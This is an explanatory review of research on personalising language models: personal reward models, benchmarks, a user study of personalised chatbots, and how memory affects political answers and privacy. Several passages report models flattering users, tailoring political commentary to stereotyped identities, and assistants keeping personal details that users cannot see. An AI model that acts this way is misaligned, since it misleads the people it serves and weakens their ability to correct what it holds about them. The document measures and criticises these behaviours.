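Training has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the method starts from the same weights for every user and adjusts them using a small part of that user's choices. In the outer loop, it tests the adjusted weights on the user's other choices, then changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the next adjustment works better.

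If the starting weights are (1.25, 1.25) and Ana chooses answer 1, one adjustment with a step size of 1 moves the weights to (1.55, 0.95). This raises the predicted chance that she prefers answer 1 from 50% to 59%, less than half of the way to the true 71%.

The outer loop also gives more weight to users whose choices remain hard to predict. With the settings Cai and colleagues chose, a user whose penalty is 0.5 above a threshold gets a weight of 0.73, while one whose penalty is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Users who are easy to predict still get some weight because training became unstable when the method concentrated almost entirely on the hardest ones.

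### Too few choices from each person

All the methods that learn from choices are short of data. In the PRISM experiment by Bose and colleagues, a new user supplied 3.87 comparisons on average. Suppose everyone is either an Ana or a Ben, and a developer classifies people by which of the two answers they pick more often. The developer gets 20% of people wrong with three choices from each person, and 4% wrong with 15. Real people differ in more than one way, so the developer would need more choices from each of them. In simulations, Chen and Rege's team found that learning separate preferences from too few choices per user could make predictions worse than learning a single shared preference.

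Choosing questions well can help a model learn a person's preferences. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method that selects which comparisons to show, and tests it with 960 people on questions about food and on images. The method found better answers than a simpler one that used the same number of questions. A model can also track its uncertainty about a person's preferences. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a range of plausible weights for a new user before settling on one set.

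Most methods fill the gap using data from other people, which works best for users who resemble them. Suppose nearly everyone is like Ana, so the model starts with weights of (2, 0.5) for a new user, Ben. He chooses the brief answer, but after one adjustment with the same step size as before, the model's estimated chance that he prefers the warm answer is still 60%. A second choice of the brief answer lowers it to 49%.

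PAL represents each user as a mixture of shared prototypes. If none of the prototypes covers a preference for very formal language, no mixture will represent a user who wants it, and more data won't help.

Cai and colleagues looked at the users whose choices each method predicted worst. For the worst tenth of PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling was right about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Much of this could be due to chance, rather than the method learning the opposite of what these users want. If every user had ten test comparisons and the method had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37%. We therefore can't use the figure to work out how many users have tastes the method is unable to learn. A fairer check would identify the worst-served users from one set of their choices and test the method on another.

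### Do personal reward models predict choices better?

Many published tests use invented users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on three widely used benchmarks, all of which construct or simulate their users' preferences. One of them, PersonalLLM, creates each user by taking a weighted average of ten existing reward models. LoRe also assumes that a person's preferences are a weighted average of this kind, so its 93% to 96% accuracy in predicting the choices of new PersonalLLM users is unsurprising.

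The results also depend on how much users disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that their performance differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. It also found that personalisation could make models up to 20% less aligned on safety.

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from real people's choices. It has 1,338 pairs from 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 16,705 pairs from 723 PRISM participants. They kept only users with at least five pairs, and only requests that GPT-4o-mini classified as ones that could benefit from personalisation. They also kept only pairs on which five model judges disagreed, which should largely ensure that a judge without information about the user does badly. The table shows the accuracy of methods based on Llama 3.1 8B.

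| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, nothing about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Model judge with memory | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Model judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| One reward model trained on everyone's choices | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same training, with SynthesizeMe added | 69.7% | 62.7% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helped the judge on Chatbot Arena, where accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra choice from the user. But a single reward model trained on everyone's choices did much better without any information about the individual, and adding SynthesizeMe to it made no reliable difference. The study's best scores were 72.2% on Chatbot Arena, from a 70-billion-parameter model with personas, and 64.3% on PRISM, from the pooled model in the table.

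The comparison with PAL isn't quite fair, because the pooled model was trained on the full datasets, including users with too little history for the personalised methods. Cai and colleagues compared the methods on more equal terms and still found little benefit from personalisation. On PRISM, the pooled model was right 64.4% of the time, PAL 61.5% and LoRe 63.0%. Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9% with the same underlying reward model as the others, and 65.3% with a newer one.

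Bose and colleagues originally reported that LoRe scored 71.0% on PRISM, against 62.5% for the pooled model. LoRe's result in the re-test is hard to reconcile with those figures. The re-test comes from a team with a rival method, but it agrees with Ryan and colleagues' finding that a pooled model is hard to beat. The 71.0% therefore needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

More data per person seems to help. For the Reddit summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons, LoRe beat the pooled model by 0.8 points in the re-test.

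A simple way to check whether a method has learned a person's preferences is to swap in parameters learned from someone else. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) did this for several methods, including PAL and LoRe, which had to pick the best of 64 candidate texts for a user. The swap changed the result by at most 0.0008 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. In this test, at least, the methods had learned what makes a text good in general but almost nothing about the individual user.

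### Answers written to suit one person

The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to separate personal fit from general quality. It uses 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of what that person needed from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those needs and another that deliberately did not. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

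Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, scoring 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.1 and the 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, an open reward model, both did worse than the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 in all three subjects.

The judges saw nothing about the user, so these scores are not evidence of personalisation. Ma and colleagues explain that personal needs overlap with what most people want, such as a clear structure. The fitting answers were also better in general, with human raters giving them 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30 to 4.55. A simple program trained on other pairs from the benchmark picked the fitting answer up to 65% of the time using only the frequency of words like "the" and "of". But the reward models probably don't rely mainly on style, since their accuracy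 barely changed when the answers were paraphrased.

Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. Training another model to turn that history into a list of likely needs restored accuracy, and often raised it above the original level. Given the true list of needs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time, so most of the difficulty is in working out what someone wants rather than recognising an answer that provides it.

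Neither benchmark shows whether a method would help a model write better answers. Ma and colleagues tested this by using six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and then to train a small language model. The rank correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the resulting answers was only 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, and six models are too few to establish even these weak correlations. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the second-best answers in both tests. A model graded the answers against the list of needs, and the people who had asked the questions did not rate them.

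The benchmarks also provide little evidence about long-term use. Personalized RewardBench has one question per person, and most users in PersonalRewardBench supplied fewer than 25 pairs. A company could learn from hundreds of conversations with the same user, which might make personal reward models much more accurate. It would also have to notice when the user's preferences change. Meta Reward Modeling, for example, assumes that they stay the same.

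## What does personalisation do for real users?

Most tests of personalised models check how well they predict choices that people have already made. To find out whether people prefer talking to such a model, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back. In September 2025, about two years after first rating AI answers, 530 people from 52 countries compared four models without knowing which was which:

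- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B
- a prompted model, which had a description of the participant in its system prompt
- a pooled model, which was the generic model after further training on everyone's choices in PRISM
- a personal model, trained on the same choices with P-DPO, which also learns a vector for each user

Each participant talked to the models about anything they liked, then about their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing, in random order. Each time, they typed an opening message, saw all four replies and picked a favourite. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, rated each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription.

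| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's choices clearly helped, but most of the benefit didn't depend on knowing whose choices they were. The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personal model's ratings advantage. The remaining gap of about 1.5 points out of 100 was statistically significant, but the two models did not differ clearly in how often participants ranked them first after the full conversation. When a participant's favourite first reply came from one of these two models, it came from the personal model 53% of the time.

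Even this small gain may not come from the personal vectors, because the two models also differed in how they were trained. A better control would give some participants the personal model with a stranger's vector. On the other hand, the pooled model may already have been partly personal. Kirk and colleagues point out that it could have picked up people's tastes from their messages alone if they returned to the same topics in the same style.

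Demographic details seem to account for most of the prompted model's poor result. Some participants got a version that had only these details, such as their age and employment status, and they rated it 52 on average. Others got a version that also had a GPT-4o summary of their earlier preferences, and they rated it 59, about the same as the generic model. This difference is larger than the personal model's advantage over the generic model, although Kirk and colleagues call the differences between versions minimal.

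The experiment also provides little evidence about how well prompting works in leading assistants. It used only small open-weight models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers had not optimised the prompts. They expect prompting to work better in the strongest models.

The preferences were two years old, which could have put the personal model at a disadvantage. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views. But the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and daily use may change which answers people want even if they would still describe their wishes the same way.

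### What did the training change?

Part of the improvement came from length. First replies averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. For every extra 100 characters, the odds that a participant would choose a reply rose by about 57%. At that rate, the trained models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds by 25% over the generic model's. The pooled model's odds were actually 31% higher, and the personal model's were 46% higher. Length could therefore explain most of the pooled model's advantage, a little over half of the personal model's, and nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage.

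Kirk and colleagues did a fuller version of this adjustment and reached similar conclusions. The personal model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more.

They also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The trained models were more sycophantic (by 0.50 points), more specific (0.46) and more relationship-seeking (0.63), meaning they acted more like a friend than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, and this held after accounting for length. An extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, an extra point of sycophancy with 2.3, and an extra point of relationship-seeking with 1.1.

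Multiplying the change in each trait by its effect on ratings gives a rough estimate of its contribution: 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. More than half of the total comes from concrete, tailored answers, which most users would be glad to have. The rest is more worrying, because people may enjoy flattery in a short conversation but be worse off after months of it. The experiment took 52 minutes on average, so it can't show whether that happens.

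These changes come from training on people's choices in general. The trait comparison groups the personal and pooled models together, so it doesn't show that personalisation made the flattery worse.

Participants also rated six sources of information that a model could use to personalise its answers. They scored each one for usefulness, comfort and respect for their autonomy. Active methods, in which users state their preferences or rate answers, averaged 74 out of 100. Passive methods, which infer preferences from information such as demographics or psychological traits, averaged 53. People saw chat history as useful but gave it lower marks for autonomy. This is awkward for companies because memory features rely on chat history.

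### Can a simulated user replace a real one?

To find out how far tests on simulated users can be trusted, Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics, stated preferences and description of their values. It then ranked the four models, in one version after reading the participant's real conversations and in the other after holding its own.

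Both versions of the simulated users broadly agreed with the real users, preferring the two trained models to the generic one, and the generic one to the prompted one. Their overall scores for the models had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the human scores, though a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The version that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the real users' preference in the experiment's main comparison.

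Predictions for individuals were much worse. The table compares them with how well each participant's own ratings predicted their ranking. For the rankings, a score of 1 means identical and 0 is what random guessing would give.

| Source of the prediction | Correct favourite | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
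| Simulated user, real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Judging by the odds in the study, participants ranked the personal model first about a third of the time. Always guessing that it was the favourite, without knowing anything about the participant, would therefore have been about as accurate as using a simulated user that held its own conversations.

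Those simulated users also ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time. Real people ranked each of the four positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users tended to discuss familiar policy questions such as universal basic income, while only real people raised subjects like abortion and British immigration. The simulated users were also more polished, more flattering and quicker to talk about themselves.

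The difference in manner affected how the models behaved. A model tended to be more sycophantic in its next reply when a real person became more sycophantic, but less so when a simulated user did. A developer who used simulated users to check whether flattery builds up over a conversation could get the opposite of the right answer.

These results suggest that if a method in the previous section has a large advantage over a generic model with simulated users, that advantage would probably carry over to people. A small advantage over pooled training might not, and that is the most important comparison for a personalisation method. However, GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly basic simulator, and researchers have since trained more elaborate ones. They could test these simulators on PRISM-X, since Kirk and colleagues have released its human and simulated data together.

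### Does ChatGPT's memory change its political answers?

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton audited ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms to measure the effect of its memory feature. A browser extension sent questions through the personal accounts of 160 participants, who lived in five states with competitive Senate races.

ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so one answer with memory and one without would differ even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

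Suppose a Democrat's answers score 0 and −0.5 with memory off, and −1 and −1.5 with memory on. The gaps between each memory-on answer and each memory-off answer are 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. Two answers with the same setting differ by 0.5 through ordinary random variation. Subtracting that 0.5 from the average gap of 1 gives the effect of memory, 0.5.

In the real data, this difference averaged 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. The answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party. If the scores follow a bell curve, an answer with memory would favour the participant's party more than an answer without memory about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

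An average this small can include some large changes. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only two of the 576 voting-advice answers recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. If memory made no difference, that would still happen a quarter of the time, so it isn't evidence that memory causes such recommendations.

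The researchers say these results are preliminary and the numbers may change. The comparison may also miss some personalisation because, as they note, models can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok consistently pander to users' ideology, but the users in its test were language models playing people with different politics. Simulated users in PRISM-X revealed more about their values than real people did, so such a test could overstate how much a typical user's politics affects the answers.

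Memory can have a larger effect when it contains something directly relevant. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models about the midterms, giving them ten fixed search results and, in most trials, a one-sentence memory about the user. When the memory said that the user liked a certain publisher, the models cited that publisher among their first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of 100. The memory "The user identifies as a Republican" shifted the cited sources to the right, by roughly as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every five answers. Memories saying that the user was a Democrat, or had a job common among supporters of one party, had no clear effect.

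Another memory described the user as distrusting the mainstream media and developing a theory about problems with the election. With this memory, the share of answers citing an article with false or conspiratorial claims rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, whose share rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it, but the difference between models is a reason to test them separately.

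The Princeton team found no substantial change in the sources ChatGPT used. This is compatible with Hagar's finding, because Hagar placed one pointed sentence directly before the question, while ChatGPT's stored memory of a real user may be mostly about unrelated topics such as recipes and spreadsheets.

### Does a model respond to who you are or what you think?

A model's memory of a user can record that they are a conservative, that they oppose a new environmental rule, or both. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these two kinds of information in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas with GPT-4.1 and turned each into a short news item with evidence for both sides. Thirteen models then commented on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a political identity, with a stated opinion,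 and with both.

The identities came from nine groups that Pew uses to describe American voters, such as "Committed Conservatives". Three model judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The next table shows how much further right the comments scored with a right-wing cue than with a left-wing one.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
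| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no view. The more a model responded to identity, the less it tended to respond to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion, so a test that used only stated opinions would make it look resistant to sycophancy, although it was among the models most affected by identity.

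With both cues, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model. This was well below the sum of the separate shifts, which ranged from 6.6 to 10.5, perhaps partly because a comment that already argues for one side may have little room to lean further. When the cues conflicted, the stereotype associated with a person's identity sometimes had more effect than their own words. After a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-wing position, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right.

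Bias from identity is also harder to notice, because users who have only filled in a profile have less reason than users who have stated an opinion to suspect that the model is agreeing with them. The judges found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts or arguments when the models knew nothing about the user, compared with 20% when they knew the user's identity and 28% when they knew the user's opinion.

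These shifts are far larger than in the Princeton audit, where answers moved towards the user's party by only about 1% of the scale's width. Fu and colleagues told the models to give an opinion and described the user's political group in detail, which a model could take as a request to tailor the comment. Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires had the same problem. In the Princeton audit, by contrast, most questions were requests for information, and ChatGPT had to infer the user's politics from old conversations.

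The exact scores are also uncertain, because the judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments written with both cues. The study is best read as showing what models can do when a profile makes someone's politics obvious.

### Are the benefits worth the risks?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, set out the case for and against personalisation when ChatGPT's memory feature was still new. They compare a shared model to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build, whereas other people gain more from a tailor. A personal model might understand a user's dialect, explain things at the right level, or describe a wedding without assuming the bride wears white. It could also give users more control over a technology that a few companies otherwise design for everyone.

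There is modest evidence that personalisation gives users a better fit. PRISM-X found a gain of 1.5 points over pooled training, but *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over several sessions, found that personalisation did not change how appropriate or competent they thought the chatbot was. Personalisation may do more for how people feel about an assistant. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), people using a stress-management chatbot that remembered their body measurements tended to feel more understood, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they did not rate its recommendations as better.

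The claim that personalisation benefits minorities still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. It is plausible, because pooled training can override a small group's preferences, but an average over 530 people can't show whether those with unusual tastes gained more than the rest. Researchers could check by comparing the personal and pooled models only among participants whose earlier choices differed most from the majority's. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues also warn that people whom the default serves badly may have to do the most work to correct it.

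Flattery is among the best-supported risks of personalisation. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students. They then asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

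Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time when it had no information about the user. A memory profile based on the student's conversations raised this by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models, between 2 and 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the memory profile, may matter more than the information about the user. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by rewording that instruction, without deleting users' memory profiles.

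*FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested how much personal information commercial assistants kept and how much of it users could see. The share of personal details that ChatGPT had stored was 47.0 percentage points higher than the share it disclosed when asked general questions about the user, and 34.9 points higher than the share in its visible memory. For Gemini, these gaps were 42.2 and 12.0 points. For Claude, both were 3.6 points. People can't correct or delete a detail they don't know an assistant has kept, which weakens the argument that personalisation gives them control.

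The stored details can be sensitive. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes an OpenAI policy against storing information such as a user's health, race or religion unless the user explicitly asks. Yet *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, warns that memory turns health questions users regard as temporary into lasting parts of their profile. These studies measure exposure but don't show how often it leads to harm such as discrimination or blackmail.

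Fu and colleagues found direct evidence that models stereotype by inferring political views from a label. The low ratings for the demographic prompts in PRISM-X suggest that users don't benefit from such guesses, although the replies were also shorter, which probably explains part of the low ratings.

The fear that personalisation will leave people with less information in common is the least tested. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue that personalised models could confirm what users already believe and divide society into groups that no longer share basic facts. The Princeton and Hagar studies show that memory can change the slant or sources of an answer, but neither measured what users believed afterwards. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a field experiment with The Washington Post, found that AI search increased the amount of news that readers had in common. That result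 may not hold for an assistant that remembers years of conversations, which is very different from a newspaper's search tool.

A single shared model can also narrow public debate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. It recommends personalisation with a required minimum of diversity.

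Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three levels of control. The law would forbid some content, such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user wants. Within the law, each company would set its own limits, for example on whether a model may adopt far-right or far-left values. Users would decide the rest, including the style of the answers and what the model remembers.

This arrangement deals well with harm to other people, but less well with harm to the user. Flattery, for example, is legal and can look like a harmless choice of style. Companies could distinguish between encouragement that a user asks for and encouragement that a model has learned to give because the user rates flattering answers highly. In the second case, the user may never have chosen to receive less criticism. An assistant could ask before it becomes less critical, and show the user what it has inferred about them.
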